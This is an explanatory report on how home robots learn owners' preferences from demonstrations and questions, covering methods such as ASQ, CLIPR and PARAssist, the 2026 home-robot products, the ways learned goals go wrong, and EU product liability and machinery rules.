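Twelve people then answered ten queries about each of two neglected features. The researchers tested the queries with the edited beliefs, with an explanation of what to focus on, with both, and with neither. Both additions significantly improved the learned reward, and the combination did best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But a simulated demonstrator had provided the initial demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features. The study therefore shows that good questions help when the robot already has information about which features it neglected.

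Participants rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among the 12 people who guided the arm in the ASQ study. Their ratings of overall workload, 17.4 and 24.2, did not differ significantly, and were closer when the physical component was excluded. Choosing between movements clearly saves physical effort, but there is no good evidence yet that it takes less mental effort.

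Directing the owner's attention also has a drawback. The robot assumes that someone who focuses on the laptop ignores everything else when choosing, so it can't learn from the answers how to trade distance from the laptop against, say, keeping a cup level. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few queries, but the reward then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally.

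If the robot wrongly lists a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a correct weight and performs worse until it gets enough answers to relearn that weight.

### An incidental feature can look well taught

The variance test flags features that vary a lot, but the gripper's position relative to the bowl hardly varies. In the earlier example, the owner's guiding was typically 2 cm off and the bowl's position varied by 1 cm. The variance of the gripper's final position is then 4 cm² relative to the cup and 5 cm² relative to the usual spot beside the bowl. Both variances are small, so the test classifies both features as carefully taught and the robot asks about neither. With the ratios in the table above, a feature that never varied would get odds of 16 to 1 in favour of attention, the highest the formula allows.

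When they introduce ASQ, Merker and colleagues mention that a feature may stay constant throughout the demonstrations, so the owner can't show how the robot should handle it. But their detection step doesn't test for this. It also assumes that features vary independently, though they acknowledge that real features are often correlated.

The language model is a partial solution. In the ASQ simulations, it had to rule out four distractors, including the distance to a bowl, and a model would probably rule out the bowl in a cup-fetching task too. If the demonstrations had left a weight of 0.5 on both the cup and the bowl, the edited beliefs in *Asking Smarter Questions* would keep the cup's weight and pull the bowl's towards zero, and the robot would go to the cup. This would remove the confusion without any questions, but only because the model has common-sense knowledge about bowls and cups.

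Common sense helps less when the incidental feature is something people often care about. In an earlier experiment, some people who wanted to keep coffee away from their own body also happened to keep it away from a laptop. A language model would classify the laptop as relevant. If the owner always sat in the same chair, the distance to the laptop would probably vary little between demonstrations, so the robot would treat that feature as well taught and never ask about it.

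In principle, preference queries could expose a tie between two features. While the demonstrations leave the cup and the bowl tied, the robot remains uncertain how to divide the weight between them, so a rule for choosing informative queries would favour ones that test this. But in the usual scene, every movement brings the gripper equally close to both targets, so no pair of movements can distinguish between them. The robot would need to show the owner an imagined scene with the bowl somewhere else. Merker and colleagues created their queries by varying the arm's path and leave repositioning objects to future work.

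A robot could more simply search the recordings for pairs of features that always occurred together and ask about those. De Haan and colleagues did something related when they queried the expert in situations where candidate policies disagreed. Neither ASQ nor the preference-query method includes such a check. For now, a robot using the approach of Peng and colleagues comes closest to asking the right question about the bowl, but it asks only after it has failed.

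### Unusual wishes and missing features

The language model filters features according to what a typical person would want. Under its instructions, a feature counts only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and anything doubtful is left out. Suppose a child in the household has a nut allergy, and the owner wants a knife with peanut butter on it kept well away from the fruit bowl. Unless the task description mentions the allergy, the model will probably reject the knife's distance from the bowl as irrelevant.

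ASQ then drops the feature altogether, so the robot can't ask about it. The preference-query method only pulls the feature's weight towards zero, and less strongly if the votes were divided, so enough answers could overcome that pull. But when the robot tells the owner to focus on a neglected feature, it treats the answer as containing no information about the features the model rejected, so the owner's unusual wish has no effect on what the robot learns.

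A filter is useful because questions about irrelevant features waste the owner's attention, and every extra feature doubles the number of sets that ASQ has to compare. A robot could keep the filter and still read out the rejected features once, so that the owner can restore any that matter.

This wouldn't help with a feature that the robot doesn't measure. If its list doesn't include people, it can't ask whether to keep coffee away from them. The search used by Peng and colleagues at least gives a warning when it finds no edit that reproduces the owner's behaviour. In their study, the correct response in those cases was that none of the listed properties explained the failure. ASQ has no equivalent warning.

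A feature can also be named correctly but measured in the wrong way. In the knife experiment, the robot measured its distance to the centre of the stove, so it could pass close to the stove's edge and still record an adequate distance. Even an owner who carefully answered a question about keeping away from the stove might not get the behaviour they wanted.

Some features have no everyday name, which makes them hard to ask about. Basu and colleagues note that their method requires features people can interpret. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that the robot use its body to ask. Their robot could ask about the angle of its hand around one axis by holding a bottle at several angles, without explaining what an axis was.

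### Wrong answers

People can misunderstand even a question about the right feature. When asked to focus on the distance to the laptop, some participants in the ASQ study thought they should show a safe working distance and passed closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

A yes-or-no answer can leave out a condition. Of the 18 people who taught the pouring tasks, 15 answered the feature queries with only a yes or no. One participant explained afterwards that pouring at different heights depended on the circumstances. Another had approved a way of pouring cereal that would work only with a full box. Some participants didn't add such details during the lesson because they doubted the robot would understand.

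Other questions are simply too hard. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to move and asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. They trace such questions to a popular selection rule called volume removal, which favours questions expected to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. They prove that this rule gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories, even though the answer would reveal nothing. Their alternative is to maximise

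information = *H*(answer) − average of *H*(answer | the owner's preferences),

where *H* is uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the owner will say. The second is the owner's own uncertainty when answering. With two nearly identical movements, each term is about 1 bit, so the question is worth nothing. If half the candidate rewards clearly favour one movement and half clearly favour the other, the owner will have no trouble answering and the question is worth 1 bit.

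Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot. In both cases, they found questions chosen for the information they would provide significantly easier than questions chosen by volume removal. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same information-based rule to choose questions.

Letting people decline to answer can help, but the benefit seems to depend on how the robot handles those responses. In a simulation by Basu and colleagues, allowing "I don't know" answers to feature queries raised the probability the robot assigned to the true reward after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. When the robot also anticipated those answers in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. This surprised Basu and colleagues, who suspect the cause was volume removal, the rule they used to select questions.

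Researchers who study ambiguous instructions face the same problem. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that KnowNo, an earlier method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, assumes that every answer is correct. When someone requests a drink and several are in view, their system asks about the attribute that best separates the candidates. If several attributes separate them equally well, it chooses the one that people find easiest to remember, based on a survey with 1,200 responses. In a test with 120 scenes, the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time. The owner in these tests already knows which drink they want, but an owner asked about the bowl has to reflect on something they may never have considered.

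### How often to ask and when to stop

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a robot simple concepts with paper shapes, such as a house with a pink triangular roof. One version of the robot asked no questions. Of the other three, one asked a question after every example, one chose when to ask, and one asked only when the person invited a question. All three versions that asked questions learned more accurately. Without questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept precisely.

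Some participants felt bombarded when the robot asked after every example. Two thirds preferred a robot that asked only when invited over one that chose when to ask. When the robot chose, most of the questions people ignored were ones whose answers it could already work out. If a household robot asks about the obvious, its owner may therefore stop answering before it asks something important.

The participants were also poor judges of when the robot had learned enough. They overestimated what it knew when it asked no questions, which could lead them to stop too early, but underestimated what it knew when it did ask. They then kept teaching after the robot had finished learning, so the questions saved no time overall. A robot that asks questions should therefore also tell its owner when it has no more questions.

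Bıyık and colleagues offer a rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. Each question carries a penalty, measured in the same units as information, and the robot asks only if the best available question is expected to yield more information than its penalty. If the penalty for an interruption is 0.2 bits and the most informative remaining question would yield 0.1, the robot stops. They prove that stopping at this point is optimal under their assumptions. The designer still has to set the penalty, and a question that the owner welcomes during a lesson may be irritating while they are cooking for guests.

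The rule also depends on the robot's estimate of its uncertainty. If the robot is confident that the owner wants it to avoid the laptop, it expects to gain almost nothing by asking, so it stops asking even if the owner was only protecting their clothes.

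## What is at stake when a robot is personalised at home

In late 2026, home robots learn mostly from people in other homes rather than from their owners. The risk of an owner accidentally teaching a robot the wrong goal is therefore still largely a problem for the next generation of products, though research robots can already learn a task from one demonstration.

### Who teaches home robots in 2026

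The Californian company Figure trained its Helix 2.5 system on recordings of human behaviour, which it gathers through an app described in its *Introducing Index*. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the app has more than 86,000 active contributors a week. Figure then trained its robot on three chores (putting toys in a basket, folding towels and making beds) and tested it in 30 homes that had supplied no training data.

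According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure used one fixed version of the system per chore in all 30 homes. It gave no credit for unfinished work and counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot completed 237 of 420 runs, or 56%. A version that learned the same chores without the human recordings completed about 9%.

These figures measure skill. A towel passed if its four corners met within an inch, and the toys always had to go in a basket. The scores did not depend on whether the household folds its towels in thirds or keeps some toys on a shelf.

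Sunday Robotics, another Californian company, also trains its wheeled robot, Memo, on data from people other than the buyer. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes operators who do real chores while wearing $400 sensor gloves that match Memo's hands.

In China, GigaAI trained its SeeLight S1 robot in a model apartment in Wuhan. Shen and Du's *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026) reports that it learned breakfast and laundry chores there in under a month. Accounts conflict on the timing of the household trial. Shen and Du wrote in June that 100 robots had entered household testing, but also that the trial would open to real households in the third quarter. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) also says the trial was planned for that quarter, while Antena 3's *Roboții umanoizi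 care fac ouă ochiuri, spală rufe și fac curat* says the robots will go to housing for technology workers first and to Wuhan families in 2027. The company says the robot keeps learning in daily use, but these accounts describe families giving it spoken commands and don't mention demonstrations.

A few products are already on sale. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) mentions humanoids from LG and Weave Robotics, and a home robot called NEO that a person in a virtual-reality headset steers through some chores. NEO's maker, 1X, is taking pre-orders at $20,000. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book remote expert supervision for harder tasks.

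None of these accounts describes a home robot that its buyer can teach by demonstration. If 1X trains NEO on its remote sessions, the demonstrator will be a remote operator who can see the cup and the bowl but doesn't know why the household does things the way it does.

### Teaching a task with one demonstration

Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks from one demonstration each. The tasks involved more than 400 objects and took under 24 hours of the demonstrators' time, or less than a minute and a half per task. Their method, MT3, stores the demonstrations instead of training a policy on them. When it receives a request, it does the following:

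1. It finds the stored demonstration whose description and object shape best match the request.
2. It estimates how the object's position and angle have changed, and moves the gripper to the corresponding place beside the object.
3. It replays the recorded gripper movement from there.

In controlled tests on a smaller set of tasks, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than all the alternatives, even when those had 50.

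MT3 receives only the target object, cut out of the camera's depth image, so a bowl beside the cup can't mislead it. But its designers have decided in advance which parts of a demonstration matter. The robot plans its own path to the target, so if the owner carried a mug the long way round to avoid a laptop, the robot does not repeat the detour. Once it reaches the target, it copies the recorded movement exactly, including any motions that served no purpose.

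Another approach is to leave a trained policy's weights unchanged and give it the demonstration as a prompt, much as people give examples to a chatbot. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) tested this on drawing, tabletop tasks and laundry. For laundry, they trained one policy to take a demonstration and another to take a verbal instruction. The training data contained only three kinds of fold.

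| Fold | Correct when named in words | Correct when shown once |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 24 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Right sleeve | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Bottom up | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

When shown the bottom-up fold, the robot folded the right sleeve instead in 6 of 25 runs. In another 4, one hand began the correct fold while the other began folding the left sleeve. In at least some of these failures, the robot seems to have learned the wrong goal, since it performed a different fold from the one it was shown.

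In simulation, Patel and colleagues trained a policy on 2,000 different drawings and then showed it how to make a new one. Its error was 80.7% lower than that of a policy given only a picture of the finished drawing. Training on a wider variety of tasks helped considerably, and it mattered more than having more demonstrations of each task.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026, describes a much larger system of this kind, unrelated to the SeeLight S1. After training on 100,000 hours of data, the system completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks from a single demonstration, compared with 9% for a similar policy that received verbal instructions. People stepped in after failures so that later steps could be scored.

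Skild AI says its model infers the goal from a demonstration instead of copying the movement. One demonstrator dropped an egg and made a mess, but the robot put its egg in with a controlled motion. Another watered a plant from a watering can, and the robot used a cup of water because it had no can.

These are sensible choices, but each depends on a guess about which parts of the demonstration were incidental. The guess comes from training on many people's behaviour, so it probably suits most people. It might not suit an owner who uses a small can because a cupful would flood an orchid.

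### Do owners still need to demonstrate?

Pretrained skills and spoken instructions may make much of this teaching unnecessary. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected the vision-language model GPT Astra to a humanoid with a small library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen and built a three-dimensional model of it. On request, it then gathered the coffee bags and threw away cartons that had gone bad. When someone said they had forgotten their medicine, it remembered which drawer the medicine was in and fetched it. The robot needed no training in that kitchen, although two showcase tasks are a small sample.

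The argument is persuasive for skills. Helix 2.5 made beds in homes where nobody had taught it, and practice on a single task can raise reliability much further. DeGeurin describes a robot in a French industrial laundry that folded white towels for 18 hours with a reported success rate of 99.5%. Words also have an advantage over demonstrations whenever the choice has a name. In the laundry test, naming the fold worked better than showing it, and an owner who asks for "the cup" rules out the bowl.

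Many household preferences have no convenient name. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes, or that the owner likes the jars pushed to one side of the fridge. An owner could say all this but probably wouldn't think to. If robots arrive already able to do chores, most of what owners still have to demonstrate will be their preferences.

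Preferences are harder to verify than skills. Figure could define a made bed before its robot entered any home, and anyone could have checked the result. The laundry robot can detect a bad fold and try again. But a robot that has put the jars on the wrong side of the fridge can't detect its mistake, because a fridge arranged by the wrong rule still looks tidy. Only an owner who looks at the fridge can tell that the arrangement is wrong.

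### Sorting by colour, type or owner

Tidying is a good example, because a few placements usually fit several rules. In *TidyBot* (2023), Wu, Antonova and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of where a person puts things and had it summarise them as a general rule. In one case, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model produced the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. In real-world tests, the robot put away 85% of objects correctly.

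The rule about colour is reasonable, but it isn't the only one that could lie behind such placements. Suppose Maria and Tom share a home. Maria puts her white T-shirt and her cream T-shirt in the drawer, and Tom's black jumper and navy jumper in the wardrobe. She could be sorting by colour, by type of garment or by owner. The rules disagree about other clothes:

| Next garment | Sorted by colour | Sorted by type | Sorted by owner |
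|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's black T-shirt | Wardrobe | Drawer | Drawer |
| Maria's white jumper | Drawer | Wardrobe | Drawer |

If Maria sorts by only one of the three rules, seeing where she puts these two garments would show which one. But she may combine colour, type and owner. With two shades, two types and two owners, there are eight kinds of garment, and the original four placements cover only two of them. The other six could each go in either place, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit what the robot has seen. The robot also can't see who owns a garment unless it has watched who wears what, so a robot that relies on images is likely to learn to sort by colour or type even if Maria sorts by owner.

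Asking Maria would help, and recent systems ask more questions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which learns preferences through conversation. A language model looks at sample requests, works out which preferences would change the answer, asks about those and writes the results as a numbered list of rules. On Housekeep, a test about where household objects belong, CLIPR chose the preferred option 47.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for TidyBot's method and 28.0% for a model with no information about preferences. On AmbiK, another test in the paper, the figures were 83.3% for CLIPR and 75.3% for TidyBot's method.

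An owner can read CLIPR's rules, which makes some mistakes easy to catch. In an excerpt from the user study, the system asked whether the participant liked drinks with a meal cold or hot. The participant answered "Cold, always", and CLIPR produced a rule to serve all drinks cold. The rule left out the condition about meals, so a robot following it would serve the morning coffee cold too. CLIPR also changed the participant's request for no caffeine after 2 pm to no caffeine after lunch.

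Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, avoid both demonstrations and interviews. They note that demonstrating a task can be hard for older adults with limited mobility, so their system watches which tasks a person does alone and which they hand to the robot. It estimates the physical and mental demands of each task and learns which demands lead the person to ask for help. For a vague request, it ranks possible tasks by

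overall score = relevance to the situation × estimated preference for help.

The robot then offers the best candidates as questions. It sometimes adds a reason, such as having seen the person in the laundry room two minutes earlier, so that the person can notice a wrong inference. But this evidence is ambiguous too. Someone who carries the laundry upstairs alone may enjoy the exercise, or may have done it because the robot was charging.

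### From nuisance to injury

How much harm a wrong rule can cause depends on what the robot is carrying. Suppose the robot makes 20 trips across the kitchen a day and passes too close to someone on one trip in a thousand, or about seven times a year. Nobody will mind if it is carrying a sponge, but seven close passes a year with a knife would be unacceptable.

| Harm | Example | Evidence so far |
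|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | The robot folds a shirt in a way the owner didn't show it | Observed in the laboratory |
| Breakage | The robot follows a background colour and makes a book fall | Observed in the laboratory |
| Permanent loss | The robot throws away a carton the owner wanted to keep | Projection |
| Injury | The robot carries a knife too close to a person | Unsafe routes in experiments, but no injury |
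| Harm to another resident | The robot brings one person's medicine to another | Projection |

The book fell in the shelf experiment described earlier, and the knife experiments involved simulated people and a cat on a real kitchen counter. Reports about robots in homes mostly concern poor skill. Shen and Du cite media reports about people who tried robot housekeeping services, where tidying four books could take more than five minutes and the robot sometimes spilled water when reaching for a mug. Chip.pl's *Chińczycy wiedzą, czego oczekujemy od robotów* (2026) links to a report of a robot that kicked a child at a show. The incident shows that these machines can hurt people, but it is not evidence about goals learned from owners.

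There seem to be no documented cases of injury at home caused by a goal that an owner accidentally taught a robot. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any owners can teach their robots yet.

Most of the methods described so far learn from one person and treat that person's habits as the household's. Suppose Maria has often asked for her medicine and the robot has learned to bring the blue box from the top drawer. Because Maria was always the speaker, the demonstrations fit "bring the blue box" and "bring the speaker's own medicine" equally well. If Tom then says he has forgotten his medicine, the robot may bring him Maria's. Similarly, a robot that learned from a resident without allergies could bring another resident food they are allergic to.

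Some safety features don't depend on what the robot has learned. Antena 3 reports that the SeeLight S1 stops at once when it detects a child or an animal nearby. This should prevent some collisions even if the robot has learned a bad route. Stopping wouldn't prevent harm that comes later, such as when a child finds medicine the robot left on a low table.

### Why errors surface after a change at home

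In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics distinguishes between a robot that has learned structure it can use elsewhere and one that is "simply exploiting familiarity". The owner can't tell which kind of robot they have while the home stays the same. Epoch AI warns against assuming that a robot's ability will transfer to a new setting unless someone has shown that it does.

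If there is a 1% chance each day that something breaks the pattern a robot relies on, the error has a 74% chance of staying hidden for a month, a 37% chance for 100 days, and less than a 3% chance for a year. By the time it appears, the owner has probably stopped watching and may not even be in the house. Epoch AI argues that a household robot can be five times slower than a person and still be useful if it works while the owner is out, but then nobody is there to stop it when it does the wrong thing.

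Moving to a new home changes the counter height, the lighting and the position of nearly everything at once. Several hidden errors may surface in the same week, and the owner will struggle to tell them apart. But a move is also an obvious time to test the robot again.

A new baby is harder for the robot to handle because the rooms may look the same. Before the birth, Maria left scissors on the coffee table, and the robot learned to put them there. She did this because only adults lived in the house. Since that was true in every demonstration, the robot could not learn that the habit depended on it. A weekend guest can cause the same problem. If the robot has learned that any coat on the sofa goes in Tom's wardrobe, it will put the guest's coat there too.

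Methods for learning preferences handle such changes differently. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the robot is in use. CLIPR accepts a new rule only if it does at least as well on the decisions made since the last revision. Suppose the old rules got all 40 decisions right before the baby arrived and all 5 wrong afterwards. A new rule that gets those 5 right but 6 of the earlier 40 wrong scores 39 out of 45, while the old rules score 40, so CLIPR rejects it. This test guards against one misleading answer, but it can also preserve an outdated habit. PARAssist trains only on a recent window of days, so old habits fade, but so does anything else the owner hasn't shown lately.

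### Who answers for a goal taught by accident

Suppose Maria teaches the robot to carry knives from the dishwasher to the knife block while she is alone in the kitchen. Months later, it carries a knife too close to a visiting friend and cuts him. In the European Union, his legal position depends partly on when the maker placed the robot on the market. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier robots stay under the 1985 directive, which was written long before household products could learn.

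Under the new directive, the friend has to show that the robot was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Teaching a robot in an otherwise empty kitchen is clearly foreseeable, so the maker would probably be liable if the robot learned a dangerous route there and caused harm.

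Makers can normally avoid liability for a defect by showing that it probably didn't exist at the time of sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, and a maker that can still send updates to the robot will find it hard to deny having control. Courts have yet to decide whether a rule the robot learned from its owner's demonstrations counts as software within the maker's control.

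Maria's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the maker owes the friend, although national law may let the friend or the maker claim against her. If the knife had cut Maria instead, a court could reduce her compensation for her own fault. An owner who demonstrated carefully and couldn't see what the robot had learned seems hard to blame. She would be easier to blame if she had watched the robot pass too close for weeks, or had answered "no" when it asked whether distance from people mattered. Robots that ask questions may therefore shift some responsibility to owners.

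The friend may also struggle to prove a defect, since a cloned policy has no readable weight for "distance from people". The directive lets courts order a maker to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury and damage to private property other than the robot, and drops the old €500 minimum for property claims, so a broken vase can count. It doesn't cover mistakes that cause no damage, such as putting clothes in the wrong drawer.

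The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is meant to prevent such accidents and applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine's behaviour evolves, its maker must include foreseeable changes in the risk assessment. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, a ban that explicitly covers the learning phase. For a home robot, that would mean fixed limits that no demonstration can override, such as a minimum distance between a knife and a person.

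The regulation may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that come under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. A maker might argue that a wirelessly connected housekeeping robot is one of these appliances.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, an international standard, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard that makers should reduce, but it predates robots that learn household habits using large neural networks. Limits on speed, force and distance can make a badly learned knife route much safer, but they do little to prevent a robot from handing Tom the wrong medicine, which it can do slowly and gently.
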